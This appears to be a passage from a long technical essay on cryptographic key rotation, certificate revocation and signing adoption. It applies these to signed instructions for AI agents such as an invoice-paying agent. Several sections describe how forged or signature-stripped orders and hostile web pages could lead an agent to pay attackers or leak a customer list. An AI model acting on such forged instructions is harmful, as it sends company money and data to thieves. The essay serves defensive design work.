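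Two sets of signatures make DNS responses larger, and large responses often need a slower type of connection. To save space, ICANN will shorten the RSA key that signs the root's records from 2,048 bits to 1,536. Several people objected that this makes the key easier to break. ICANN replied that each such key is used for only about 110 days, which is too short for an attack with current capabilities. Its security advisory committee agreed, but recommended an independent estimate of what such an attack would cost.

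In September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Anyone who can factor the number in an RSA public key can work out the private key. Weis said 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large fleets of GPUs.

The work needed by the best known general method for factoring a number *N* grows roughly as

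exp(1.923 · (ln *N*)^(1/3) · (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)).

By this formula, factoring a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as factoring RSA-896, and a 1,536-bit key takes about 3 million times as much. The root's temporary keys therefore look safe for 110 days, unless somebody finds a better method. The committee's independent estimate would still be useful, because the public factoring record had been 829 bits since 2020 and was then broken twice in 16 days.

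A large quantum computer would break both ECDSA and RSA, so ECDSA isn't a permanent answer. NIST has standardised replacements, including ML-DSA, a signature algorithm based on lattices. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. NIST said in response on 3 December, in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security*, that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. A company could reasonably choose ML-DSA for its agents today, but it would be unwise to build software that can't use any other algorithm.

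During a change, a verifier that knows both algorithms can follow one of two rules:

Verify₁ ∨ Verify₂, or Verify₁ ∧ Verify₂.

When a message is signed with two algorithms, the verifier can accept either signature or require both. Accepting either keeps older software working, but an attacker only has to break the weaker algorithm. DNSSEC resolvers generally accept either, so the root zone gets the full benefit of ECDSA only once it retires RSA. If the verifier requires both, an attacker has to break both algorithms, but a fault in either signature blocks a genuine message.

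For payment orders, the second rule seems better once all of the company's software supports both algorithms. Signature size is much less of an obstacle than in DNS. An ML-DSA signature takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for the common form of ECDSA, but that is small next to an invoice PDF.

### What to build in before the first key

The company has a large advantage over ICANN because it can list its own agents. Each agent could report which keys it trusts, in a message signed with its own key, and the IT department could wait for every report before switching keys. ICANN declined to tie its schedule to reports from resolvers, partly because those reports had proved unstable when it revoked the old key in 2019. Reliance on that key seemed to fall at first, but query traffic then gradually rose again. A company can find out which agent sent an odd report and fix that agent. If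 an agent has been offline for months, the company can set a deadline after which somebody has to enrol it again.

Replacing keys and algorithms only works if the message format and the agents' software allow for it from the beginning. Each signature should identify the key that made it, and the software should be able to hold several trusted keys at once. The software should look up the algorithm in its own record for that key. If it used whatever algorithm the message specified, an attacker could choose the weakest one the software supported.

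The company should also install a second trust anchor on the first day and keep its private key offline in separate hardware, which gives it the same reserve that IANA wants for the root. Hardware problems can still disrupt this plan. Wessels and Arends explain that ICANN generated a new root key in 2023 and then abandoned it because the modules that protected it had reached the end of their manufacturer's support.

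A company can also switch in stages, which the root can't do. It could begin with an agent that only drafts payments, watch it for a week, and then move on to agents that send money. It should keep the old key until the longest-lived order signed with it has expired. If managers sign standing orders for 90 days, *S* is 90 days, and retiring the key after a month would stop payments that nobody had cancelled.

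Rehearsals should include a test system with its clock set past every expiry date, and agents that start from old images. Suppliers and customers whose software checks the company's signatures will be harder to prepare for. Like ICANN, the company can't list all of those verifiers or update them, so it should publish each new key many months before using it.

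## Revoking a stolen or misissued key

A planned key replacement can take months, but if a thief has the manager's phone with the signing key on it, the company needs to disable that key within hours. The IT department can revoke the manager's certificate in a minute, but the payment software must then receive notice of the revocation. Browser makers have worked on the same problem for decades, with mostly disappointing results.

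### Revocation lists

APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) reproduces a 1,562-entry certificate revocation list (CRL) from Let's Encrypt, the largest web certificate authority. The list was issued on 22 April 2026 and valid until 1 May, so software that downloaded it on the day of issue could miss new revocations for nine days.

The size of revocation lists was a bigger obstacle to checking them. Mozilla's *CRLite* counts about 3,000 lists from the CAs that Firefox accepts. They total 300 MB, and a browser can keep its copy current only by downloading them again. It could fetch just the list it needs, but the user would have to wait. CAs also pay for the downloads. *Clubcards for the WebPKI* (Schanck, 2025) cites a Cloudflare estimate that one CA's bandwidth bill rose by $400,000 a month in 2014, after the Heartbleed bug led to mass revocations. Browsers typically didn't check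 the lists when they connected to a site.

Even if a company with 500 managers and agents revoked every key it had, its revocation list would be about 20 kilobytes, small enough for its software to download a fresh copy every minute.

### Asking the issuer

With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a browser sends the CA a certificate's serial number and gets back a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". "Good" means only that the CA hasn't revoked a certificate with that number, and the CA may never have issued one. The answer may also be out of date, since it can be valid for days. One example that APNIC reproduces was valid for seven.

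The method failed because browsers accepted a certificate when they got no answer from the CA, a policy engineers call soft-fail. Hotel Wi-Fi often blocks everything except its own login page, and a CA's servers sometimes go down. If browsers had rejected certificates in those cases, they would have cut users off from working sites, and attackers could have taken down thousands of sites by flooding one CA's servers with traffic.

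An attacker who can use a stolen web key can usually also block the browser's revocation check, because both require control of the victim's connection. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post by the Google engineer Adam Langley, compares soft-fail, in which the browser accepts a certificate when the check gets no answer, to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". The checks also took a median of about 300 milliseconds and let the CA see which sites each user visited. Chrome stopped making them for most certificates that year.

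In ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), Langley allowed one exception. Someone who emails a signed malicious program doesn't control the recipient's connection, so they can't block the revocation check. Checking then helps even under soft-fail, which accepts a signature when the check gets no answer. Agents would face both attackers who can block checks and attackers who can't. A thief who emails the invoice agent an order signed with the manager's stolen key probably can't block the agent's status checks, but a dishonest relay could if the checks went through it.

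A website can also fetch the CA's answer itself and send it with its certificate, which is called stapling. This removes the delay and the privacy problem. But a thief can attach a "good" answer saved from before the revocation, or leave the answer out if the certificate has no marker requiring one.

At the start of 2025, Let's Encrypt's OCSP servers handled about 340 billion requests a month, according to APNIC. Let's Encrypt turned them off on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason. Let's Encrypt had pointed out earlier that even a CA that kept no records of users' visits could be legally compelled to collect them. Google's CA also planned to drop OCSP, but delayed the change to 1 May 2026 for customers who still depended on it, according to Google Trust Services' *October 2025* (2025).

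OCSP's faults matter less inside a company. Before every payment, the payment software could check with an internal service that the manager's key hasn't been revoked, and refuse to pay if it got no answer. Nobody would mind a delay of 300 milliseconds, and no browsing history would leak. A relay that blocked the query would only stop the payment. However, payments would also stop whenever the status service broke.

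### Sending the list to the browser

Chrome replaced online checks with CRLSets, short lists of revocations that Google sends to every copy of the browser. To defeat them, a thief has to block a user's updates continuously from the moment of revocation, not just during the attack. But Mozilla found that recent CRLSets included only about 35,000 of some four million revocations, or roughly 1%. According to The Chromium Projects' *CRLSets*, Google doesn't publish the process that generates the lists.

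Langley had hoped CAs would mark which revocations were urgent and which were administrative, but they mostly didn't. Mozilla says about half of revocations still come without a stated reason, so it concluded that a browser needs data on every revocation.

Firefox's system, CRLite, compresses the whole set. It relies on Certificate Transparency, because the public logs tell Mozilla in advance about nearly every certificate a browser will meet. Suppose there are *n* valid certificates and *m* revoked ones. Mozilla builds two filters:

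1. The first flags every revoked certificate, but also flags a fraction 2^(−*k*) of the valid ones by accident.
2. Mozilla runs every known certificate through the first filter and collects those that it flags. The second filter stores roughly one bit for each of these, which separates the revoked certificates from the accidents.

Together they take about

*mk* + *m* + *n* / 2^*k* bits.

In November 2024 there were about 900 million valid certificates and 8 million revoked ones. With *k* = 6, the formula gives 70 million bits, or about 8.8 MB. Schanck reduced this to 6.7 MB by grouping certificates by issuer, since some CAs revoke far more often than others. Updates averaged 26.8 kilobytes every six hours. In the version Mozilla released, Firefox updates its copy every 12 hours and downloads about 300 kilobytes a day. Mozilla turned this version on for all desktop users in Firefox 137.

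### Who checks what in 2026

In April 2026 Geoff Huston, who wrote the APNIC article, got a certificate from Let's Encrypt for a test domain and revoked it the same day. He confirmed that the certificate was on the CA's revocation list, waited 48 hours and visited the site. Firefox, Chrome and Safari all accepted the certificate.

The Firefox result is surprising, given that Mozilla says CRLite includes all revocations. The certificate was only two days old, however, and may have been too new for the filters to cover. Schanck found that they had information on 93% of the certificates that users of a test version encountered. Firefox did better in two informal tests. In *Revoked Test Certs Show "Valid"*, a thread on Let's Encrypt's forum, it rejected a revoked certificate that Edge, Brave and Safari accepted. In *Information on macOS tracking/updating of CRLs*, a post on Apple's developer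 forum, Firefox and Chrome usually blocked a well-known test site that Safari let through.

| Browser | Source of revocation data | Huston's certificate | Other revoked test sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Google's list, about 1% of revocations | Accepted | Usually blocked one |
| Firefox on desktop | CRLite, nearly all logged certificates | Accepted | Rejected one, usually blocked another |
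| Safari | Apple doesn't appear to say | Accepted | Accepted both |
| Edge and Brave | Probably a list like Chrome's | Not tested | Accepted one |

These few tests can't give a failure rate, but they suggest that the owner of an ordinary website shouldn't count on revocation to stop a thief within two days. In a major incident, browser makers can push an emergency update. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) calls revocation "rarely effective in practice", which still seems right for most sites.

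### Certificates that expire within days

Langley's preferred solution was to make certificates valid for only a few days. The CA then revokes a certificate by not renewing it. This needs no revocation list or query because every verifier already checks the expiry date. A CA outage of a few hours does no harm. DNSSEC works similarly, since resolvers have to fetch keys again once their stored copies expire. A reader of the APNIC article recalls that in the late 1990s, certificates for mobile phones lasted 48 hours and were renewed daily because the phones couldn't handle revocation lists.

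Web certificate lifetimes are slowly getting shorter. Let's Encrypt plans to cut its own from 90 days to 45, but Huston doubts this will improve security much, because attackers now need minutes rather than months. He also considers revocation too slow, calling it "same-week service in a nanosecond world".

Langley noted that the certificate could change every few days while the private key stayed the same. That is convenient for a website but a poor choice for the manager's phone. Certificates are public, so each renewal for the same key would let a thief who had copied that key use it for another few days. If the phone made a new key each time, a thief who had copied the old one only once would be locked out at the next renewal. The renewal must also depend on something other than the current key, such as a fresh login by the manager, or the thief could use the stolen key to get a new certificate.

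### DigiCert's 24 hours

Revocation can also fail because the CA is reluctant to carry it out. Rowley reported that in July 2024 DigiCert found it had to revoke 83,267 certificates, belonging to 6,807 customers, because of the missing underscore in its domain checks. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) quotes the industry rule, which gives a CA 24 hours to revoke a certificate once it has evidence that it shouldn't rely on the domain check.

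DigiCert first said it didn't expect a delay. It then took 20 hours to compile the list of certificates, partly because the team with access to the data wasn't available. It emailed customers at 22:36 UTC on 29 July and counted the 24 hours from that email. Critics argued that the 24 hours had begun when DigiCert learned of the problem. If they began with DigiCert's public report that morning, less than four hours remained when it emailed customers.

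Some customers thought the email was phishing, and others said they never got it. DigiCert said many operators of critical infrastructure, telecommunications networks, cloud services and health systems couldn't replace their certificates in time without interrupting service.

One of these customers, Alegeus Technologies, went to court. It runs a payment platform for employee health benefits and had 72 of the certificates. To replace them, it had to work with hundreds of clients, and its contracts generally promised those clients much more than 24 hours' notice. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), Alegeus also argued that millions of people could lose access to their health accounts, that a week's delay would not harm DigiCert, and that DigiCert had made the error.

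The court granted a temporary restraining order on 30 July, a few hours before the deadline. The order protected only Alegeus, but within an hour DigiCert had extended the deadline for everyone to up to 120 hours. Many customers then claimed exceptional circumstances. Rowley says reviewing the claims overwhelmed the staff, so DigiCert gave up sorting them and delayed nearly all the revocations until 3 August, almost four days late. DigiCert blamed the delay mainly on customers who still replaced certificates by hand, though some with automated systems also missed the deadline.

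Google's Chrome team said it had no authority to grant exceptions to the rule, but that the delay alone was no reason to punish DigiCert. A month earlier, the team had announced that Chrome would stop accepting certificates from Entrust, another CA, partly because of late revocations.

The delay may have done little harm. A reader of *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* objected that Alegeus had plainly authorised its own 72 certificates, so leaving them valid for a few more days put nobody at risk. That is a good argument about those certificates, but DigiCert couldn't reliably tell from its records which random values had lacked the underscore, let alone which certificates an impostor might have obtained. A 24-hour rule makes sense when a CA can't tell which certificates are bad, even though most of the disruption falls on honest customers.

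Alegeus and DigiCert later agreed to drop the order. Palmer (2025), in *Mitigations needed for legal action imposing delayed revocation*, worried that other unprepared customers would copy the tactic. He suggested setting a revocation deadline too short for anyone to go to court first, or having browsers automatically remove any CA that revokes late. One participant in the discussion replied that it would be unethical to make a CA's staff choose between obeying a court and keeping their business. Another pointed out that a court could forbid a CA to publish its next revocation list, and the old list would expire in about a week. Palmer's proposals seem unlikely to work well while customers can't replace certificates quickly.

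### Keys that nobody dares to revoke

A company's own IT department could end up in DigiCert's position. If the finance department's CA key leaks on the last day of the month, revoking it stops every manager's orders, including payroll. Somebody senior will probably ask for a delay. *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* (2016) calls this the "too-big-to-be-revoked" problem.

The company can make the decision easier by limiting what each key covers. *Managed TLS Under Migration* describes web certificates that cover several domains, so a problem with one domain forces the CA to cut off the others. Agents that share a key would have the same problem. The company could also prepare a second CA key and keep replacement certificates ready, signed with that key. Its software should fetch them automatically, since an emailed warning may look like phishing. The company should also avoid Alegeus's mistake of promising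 clients long notice before changing a key.

If a manager's signing key is stolen, the IT department may not need to revoke it first. If the payment software looks up each manager's payment limit in a directory before every payment, the department can set that manager's limit to zero, which stops the thief at the next payment. The manager's other signatures continue to verify while the department works out what happened.

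### Choosing the revocation date for signed software

When a CA revokes a web certificate, browsers should refuse new connections. A revoked code-signing certificate also affects programs that customers installed long ago. These programs often carry an independent timestamp *t*. The CA chooses a revocation date *d*, and the verifier accepts a program only if

*t* < *d*.

Suppose a publisher has used one certificate since January 2025. A thief copies the key on 1 March 2026 and signs malware with it every week until the publisher notices on 20 April. The CA could choose any of three dates:

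| Revocation date | Malware signed in March and April | The publisher's own programs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April 2026, when the publisher noticed | Still verifies | All still verify |
| 1 March 2026, when the theft happened | Fails | Those signed since March fail |
| January 2025, when the certificate began | Fails | All fail |

The best revocation date is the date of the theft, but the publisher often doesn't know it. Logs may show when the first malware appeared, but the key could have been stolen weeks earlier. If the CA picks a date that is too late, malware signed before it stays valid indefinitely, because its timestamp is genuine. If the date is too early, customers get warnings about legitimate programs, and the publisher has to re-sign and redistribute them.

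After the 2026 theft through its support chat, DigiCert backdated each certificate's revocation to the day it was issued, according to Borecraft, NewMaxx's website. This was an easy choice for the 27 certificates that the attacker had collected, because the rightful customers had never received them and so had signed nothing with them. The choice was harder for Nikon, because its customers had already signed genuine photographs.

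*PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* applies the same idea to CAs. Each revocation message specifies the period during which the revoked CA certificate was legitimate. Signatures the CA made in that period can remain valid if a public log shows when it made them.

An agent's stored instructions have the same problem as installed software. If the manager's key also signed the invoice agent's standing instructions, revoking that key from the start would leave the agent without standing instructions until somebody re-signed them. Signing those instructions with a separate, well-protected key would avoid this.

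Payment orders are simpler. Once the company revokes a manager's key, the payment software should reject every pending order signed with that key, whatever the timestamp. The manager can sign any genuine order again in a minute. The company should also check payments already made, going back to the earliest possible date of the theft.

### How many forged orders get through

A formula shows which of these delays matter most. Let *r* be the number of forged instructions that agents accept per hour while a stolen key works. *W* is the number of hours it takes to detect the theft, revoke the certificate and distribute the revocation notice. *L* is the remaining life of the certificate in hours, with *L* > *W*, and *c* is the share of traffic whose verifiers check for revocation.

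For the first *W* hours, every verifier accepts the forgeries, so the thief gets *rW* through. After that, the share *c* rejects them, but the remaining 1 − *c* continues to accept them until the certificate expires. This adds *r*(1 − *c*)(*L* − *W*). The total is

*N* = *r*[*W* + (1 − *c*)(*L* − *W*)].

Assume that the thief gets 1,000 forged instructions an hour accepted across many agents. Detection takes 48 hours, and the CA uses the full 24 hours that the web rule allows. Distribution takes another four, the most that DigiCert (2024) told customers to expect after its mass revocation. That makes *W* = 76. The certificate has 200 days left, the current maximum for the web, so *L* = 4,800. If 80% of traffic goes through verifiers that check, then

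*N* = 1,000 × [76 + 0.2 × 4,724] = 1,020,800.

About 93% of these forgeries go to the fifth of traffic where nobody checks. Unchecked traffic receives more forgeries than checked traffic until *c* exceeds about 98.4%. The assumed 80% would be high for the web. If only 5% of traffic went through verifiers that recognised an ordinary revoked certificate, the total would be about 4.6 million. If the key were stolen with 100 days left on the certificate, and the other original assumptions held, including the 80%, the total would fall to about 541,000.

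Now suppose that credentials last 24 hours and the company stops renewing them when it detects the theft after 48. In the worst case, the last renewal happened just before that, so the thief has 72 hours and gets at most

1,000 × (48 + 24) = 72,000

forged instructions accepted. This is slightly better than the 76,000 that the long-lived certificate would allow if every verifier checked for revocation. It also doesn't depend on *c*, as long as every verifier checks the expiry date and has an accurate clock.

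Detection takes up 48 of the 72 hours. Cutting it to four hours would reduce the total to 28,000 forgeries, while cutting the credential's life from 24 hours to one would reduce it only to 49,000. Even 48 hours may be optimistic, because in the 2026 case DigiCert didn't find the second infected computer until about 12 days after the attack began. With that delay, about 312,000 forgeries would be accepted even if credentials lasted only 24 hours.

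The easiest way to speed up detection is probably an app that notifies the manager of every payment made in their name and runs on a different device from the one that holds the key. If a manager noticed a strange payment within an hour, the credential's lifetime would again account for most of the delay, and shortening that lifetime would be worthwhile.

The formula also counts instructions rather than damage, and agents can do damage quickly. If the company's account holds $500,000 and each forged order pays out $4,200, then at 1,000 orders an hour the account is empty in about seven minutes. Revoking the key after that does not recover the money. A single forged order is enough to make an agent email the customer list to a stranger.

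So the company also has to reduce *r*, which it can do without changing the keys. If its payment software makes at most 20 payments an hour, the worst case with 24-hour credentials drops from 72,000 forged orders to 1,440. A daily spending limit works even better. The company could also hold large payments to new accounts for two days, which would give it time to notice the theft but would delay payment to some suppliers who really had changed banks.

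## How widely signing was adopted, and what unsigned messages do to it

A signature protects a message only if the sender signs it and the recipient's software refuses it when the check fails. If senders sign a share *s* of messages, a share *v* of recipients enforce the check, and the two are independent, then signatures protect a share

coverage = *s* · *v*.

If half of all senders sign and half of all recipients check, signatures protect a quarter of the messages. The share is higher if the senders who sign deal mostly with the recipients who check.

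### Leaving the signature off

While *s* is small, recipients have to accept unsigned messages, because most genuine messages are unsigned. A relay can then change 4471 to 4417 and delete the manager's signature instead of forging a new one, and the altered message will look like any other unsigned message.

So *s* · *v* overstates the protection against anyone who can rewrite messages, unless the recipient knows in advance which senders sign. If the recipient knows this for a share *k* of the signed messages, coverage against such an attacker is *s* · *k* · *v*. In DNSSEC, *k* is 1, because the parent zone supplies signed proof of whether the zone below it signs. Pinning gives recipients the same knowledge about model providers that sign their responses. For content credentials, *k* is close to zero, because platforms often strip them from genuine pictures.

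A missing signature is suspicious in itself only when nearly everyone signs. Let *a* be the share of messages that are forgeries, all of them unsigned, and let *s* now be the share of genuine messages that carry a signature. The share of unsigned messages that are forged is

*a* / [*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*)].

With one forgery in every 1,000 messages, this gives:

| Genuine messages with a signature | Unsigned messages that are forged |
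|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 9.1% |
| 99.9% | 50% |

Raising the share of genuine orders that are signed from 5% to 50% takes a great deal of work, but it makes a missing signature only slightly stronger evidence that an order is hostile. For the $4,200 payment with a $40 late fee, refusing was cheaper once the chance of a hostile order passed about 0.9%. By that test, the company should start refusing unsigned orders when about 90% of genuine orders are signed.

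### DNSSEC after twenty years

People who quote a DNSSEC adoption rate of 30% or 40% are usually giving *v*, the share of users whose resolvers enforce signatures. APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) puts validation at 36% in 2025 and the share of domains with a working chain of trust at 7%. By late 2026, *v* was roughly 40%.

Other estimates of *s* are slightly lower. Misell, Steurer and colleagues scanned 287.6 million domains for *Measuring the Deployment of DNSSEC Bootstrapping Using Authenticated Signals* (2025) and found that 5.5% were correctly signed, 93.2% were unsigned and 0.2% failed validation. The remaining 1.1%, about 3.1 million domains, had signatures but no matching record in the parent zone, so resolvers treat them as unsigned and the signatures give no protection. Dukhovni counted about 25 million signed domains in *DNSSEC scans for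 insecure keys* (2026), which is about 6% of the 392.5 million registrations in CircleID's *DNIB Reports 392.5 Million Domain Name Registrations in Q1 2026* (2026).

With *v* = 0.4 and *s* between 0.055 and 0.07, coverage is between 2% and 3%. Weighting domains by use raises it slightly. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) reports that 9.9% of queries to Cloudflare's resolver that quarter reached signed domains, which would make coverage about 4%. That estimate may be too high, because the share had been about 8% for over a year, and part of the jump in August may come from a change in how Cloudflare classifies answers.

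The two shares aren't fully independent. Several European countries score high on both, so a lookup there is more likely than average to be protected at both ends. In Ghana, by contrast, validation rose from roughly 20% of users to about 98%, largely because one mobile operator, MTN Ghana, switched it on, according to CircleID's *DNSSEC Validation Climbs Across Africa Ahead of Root Key Rollover*. But the country's own domain, .gh, has no chain of trust from the root, so coverage for .gh names is zero.

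Checking spread faster than signing because one network operator can turn it on for millions of customers, whereas signing takes a separate decision for each domain. Signing is far more common when the hosting company makes that decision. Misell and colleagues found signatures on 45.3% of domains at Google Domains (now part of Squarespace) and 43.9% at OVH, both of which sign by default, compared with 0.2% at GoDaddy, the largest operator in the scan. Seven of the 20 largest operators didn't offer DNSSEC, and others treated it as an advanced or premium feature.

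### Why domain owners don't sign

A domain's owner spends the money or effort to sign it, while visitors get most of the benefit. The owner also takes on a new risk, because a signing mistake can make the domain disappear from the internet (Belson, Rodrigues and colleagues, *Some TXT about, and A PTR to, new DNS insights*).

Let *C* be the yearly cost of signing. Let *B* be the yearly loss to the owner from forged answers that signing would prevent if every resolver checked, and *qL* the yearly loss from outages that signing would cause if every resolver checked. Both effects reach only the users whose resolvers do check, so signing pays for the owner only if

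*v* · (*B* − *qL*) > *C*.

Signing looks worse to an owner as more people check signatures, if the owner expects to lose more from botched key replacements than from forgery. Many owners probably expect this, because they have read about outages but never noticed a forged DNS answer. Web certificates also stop many of the same attacks, so *B* is small.

Automation reduces both *C* and *q*. In the method APNIC describes, a domain publishes its new key information, signed with its existing key, and the registry retrieves it without anyone copying values into a web form. The registry can refuse an update that would break validation. Several country registries already use this method, but .com, with 159.4 million domains, can't adopt it until ICANN approves.

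Some registries also give a discount for signed domains. Sweden's is 10 kronor a year and Switzerland's is 1 franc. Six of the 20 operators that publish the most automation records are Swiss, and Misell and colleagues credit such discounts for this. That is plausible, because a company that hosts 50,000 domains could save 50,000 francs by signing them all. But the Swiss registry also adopted the automation early, and the study can't separate the two effects.

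Requiring signatures has worked better than paying for them. The US government ordered its agencies to sign their domains. The Internet Society's *State of DNSSEC Deployment 2016* found signatures on about 88% of the .gov zones it measured, compared with about 0.5% of .com zones.

CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn’t Need a Better Story* (2026) argues that habit matters more than technical skill in DNSSEC adoption. In its survey of 905 domains, 33.8% of government domains outside the US mandate were signed, compared with 20.4% for the largest cloud companies. The survey averaged only about 75 domains per sector, so that gap could be chance. Still, the cloud companies have some of the world's best network engineers and leave most of their domains unsigned, which suggests that skill alone is not enough.

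### How web encryption became normal

HTTPS had similar problems until about 2015. Website owners typically had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and remember to renew it. Today, well over 90% of the pages people load in major browsers use HTTPS.

In 2015 Let's Encrypt began giving free certificates to any server that passed an automatic check that it controlled its domain. Hosting companies built this into their services, so many site owners now have a certificate without having requested one.

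Browser makers gave the remaining site owners a reason to adopt encryption. In 2017, Chrome began to label unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for a password or card number, and in 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. Customers of a shop that still didn't use encryption would see the label. An unsigned domain, by contrast, looks the same to visitors as a signed one.

Browser makers first put warnings on the unencrypted pages where interception did the most harm, then extended them to other pages as more sites adopted encryption. If they had put a warning on every unencrypted page in 2015, it would have appeared on much of the web, and people would have learned to ignore it.

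They had another advantage over DNSSEC's supporters, because *v* was close to 1 from the start. A few companies make nearly all browsers, and each browser checks certificates by default.

An attacker who controls the Wi-Fi in a café can still keep a visitor on the unencrypted version of a site, where the browser checks no certificate. To prevent this, a site can tell browsers to accept only encrypted connections from then on, and browsers also come with a built-in list of sites that require encryption. These measures raise *k* for the sites that use them.

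### Operating systems and package registries

Apple makes developers sign their software. An iPhone normally runs only apps with a signature that Apple accepts, and a Mac by default blocks downloaded programs that lack one. Windows has looser rules for ordinary programs but normally won't load an unsigned driver. Apple charges developers $99 a year, and they pay because they would otherwise lose nearly all their customers on its devices. Unlike a domain owner, a developer bears both the cost of signing and the penalty for not signing.

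Most package registries have left signing optional. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, compared registries with different policies:

| Registry | Policy on signing | Signatures that were sound |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java) | Required | 68.5% |
| PyPI (Python) | Discouraged | 50.2% |
| Docker Hub (container images) | Optional, with dedicated tools | 100% |
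| Hugging Face (AI models) | No position | 20.2% |

Maven required packages to be signed, and nearly all were, but almost a third of the signatures were unsound, for instance because the key had expired or couldn't be found, so they can't count towards *s*. Docker Hub didn't require signing, but its tools produced sound signatures. A registry therefore seems to need both a signing requirement and good tools.

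News of major attacks had no visible effect on signing in any of the four registries, which is a reason to doubt that a scandal would fix the problem for agents. The comparison assumes that developers behave alike across registries, which is doubtful for Java programmers and AI researchers, but the effect of Maven's rule is too large to be explained by differences between developers.

PyPI had neither a rule requiring signatures nor good tools for signing, and few of its files had signatures that could be verified. For years, it let developers upload signatures made with PGP, an old encryption program whose users manage their own keys. It stopped accepting them in May 2023. According to *Removing PGP from PyPI* (Stufft, 2023), developers had uploaded about 50,000 signatures in three years, using 1,069 keys. Around 30% of the keys weren't on the major public key servers, and nearly half of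 the rest couldn't be meaningfully verified for other reasons, which left 36% usable. Stufft calculates that even if the usable keys had made all the signatures, those signatures would have covered only 0.3% of the files.

PyPI was partly responsible for this. In *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI*, a discussion on Python's forum, a participant says that PyPI's administrators had talked for years about dropping the feature, which discouraged projects such as OpenStack from relying on it. Developers had little reason to learn a difficult tool that PyPI might soon stop supporting.

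PyPI's replacement avoids most of these problems. It uses provenance attestations, the signed build records that the TanStack packages carried. The project's build service creates the signature, so developers have no long-lived key to lose. According to PyPI (2024), the registry accepts an attestation only after verifying it. Some projects use "trusted publishing", in which the build service logs in on the project's behalf. Sigstore, the project behind the signing system, says those that do so through PyPI's standard GitHub tool get attestations by default.

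In 2025, 17% of uploads carried an attestation, according to PyPI (2025). A little over 20% came through trusted publishing, which attestations require. So roughly four out of five eligible uploads had one, much as default signing worked at OVH.

The share of packages with attestations is much lower than the share of uploads with them, probably because many packages are no longer updated. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) checked the latest version of packages on four registries, including npm and PyPI, and found attestations on between 2.0% and 6.6%, depending on the registry. They are only slightly more common among popular packages. One developer's audit, *I audited the top 50 npm packages* (2026), found provenance for six of the 50 most downloaded, and two of those six shared a release process.

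All these figures are for *s*. Registries mostly leave checking to the user. npm's *Viewing package provenance* describes verification as something people can do after they download a package. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) reports that NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET, has its own signature, but it is optional and installation doesn't enforce it by default.

An attacker who steals a developer's password can therefore upload a malicious version with no attestation, and most people will install it as usual. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* discusses a case where attackers uploaded malicious releases directly to PyPI. If the project had used attestations and its users had recorded them in a lock file, a missing one would have stood out. The lock file raises *k* even if other projects don't sign.

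### Who could require signatures for agents

Signed instructions would probably spread only if somebody could insist on them, as Apple and the browser makers did.

Large employers are in the best position to adopt signing. A company that runs the invoice agent pays for the keys and also loses the money if a forged order gets through. It can require every manager to sign and configure its payment software to refuse unsigned orders, without asking another organisation to change.

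The developers of agent frameworks, the software kits that programmers use to build agents, choose the default settings. A framework could create keys during installation, sign each instruction automatically and reject unsigned ones unless the programmer turned off the check. The experience of OVH and PyPI suggests that many programmers would keep these defaults. But if a framework rejects a new user's first message because it is unsigned, that user may switch to a competitor, so the developers have a reason to leave the check off by default.

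Tool registries, which list tools that agents can connect to, could follow Maven and refuse unsigned listings. They could also follow PyPI's newer system and verify each signature before accepting it. These checks would help agents get the genuine tool, but would not protect them from hostile text that a genuine tool may return.

Few companies provide leading models, so model providers most resemble browser makers. They could sign their responses and reserve a place in each prompt for validly signed instructions. But a provider that refused all unsigned prompts would break nearly every existing application. It could start with high-risk cases, as Chrome did, and require signatures only for requests that give the model access to payments or other high-risk tools. Even then, the provider would need to know which keys each customer trusts, and many customers might prefer to check signatures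 in their own software.

Signed requests from agents will probably spread sooner than signed instructions to them. A website can block an agent that doesn't identify itself, and a card network could refuse a purchase without a signed mandate. Either gives the agent's operator an immediate reason to sign. Nobody is in a similar position to penalise someone who publishes an unsigned web page that an agent reads.

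### A company's agents and the open web

A single company can realistically achieve full coverage for orders, because its IT department can give every manager and agent a key and make every agent check signatures. Then *s*, *v* and *k* are all 1 for payment orders, and stripping a signature only gets the order rejected.

Even a small share of unsigned messages causes problems, because agents combine messages from many sources. If a task depends on 20 internal messages, and each has an independent 95% chance of being signed, all 20 will be signed only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). An agent that required every signature would stop on nearly two tasks in three, and somebody would soon turn the check off. During the changeover, the company should enforce signatures for one type of order at a time, starting with payments. It should limit exceptions to named senders who don't have keys yet, because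 a general exception for unsigned messages would let an attacker pose as anyone.

Most text that an agent reads on the open web will never be signed. The people who wrote old pages no longer maintain them, and people who write new ones would gain little by signing. HTTPS doesn't solve this, because it doesn't sign the text itself. Even if page signing were adopted as widely as DNSSEC, an agent that compared 30 websites would find signatures on about two.

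This matters less if only the manager's signed request counts as permission to act. Unsigned pages then don't weaken the check on that request, though a hostile page can still distort the comparison.

The difficult cases are messages from outsiders that the company wants to act on, such as a supplier's notice of new bank details. A supermarket chain could tell its suppliers that it will pay only signed invoices, and most would comply because they want the business. A firm with 40 employees can't make its electricity company sign messages, so it will have to accept unsigned notices for years and confirm each one by phone.

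## Estimating how often signed instructions would fail

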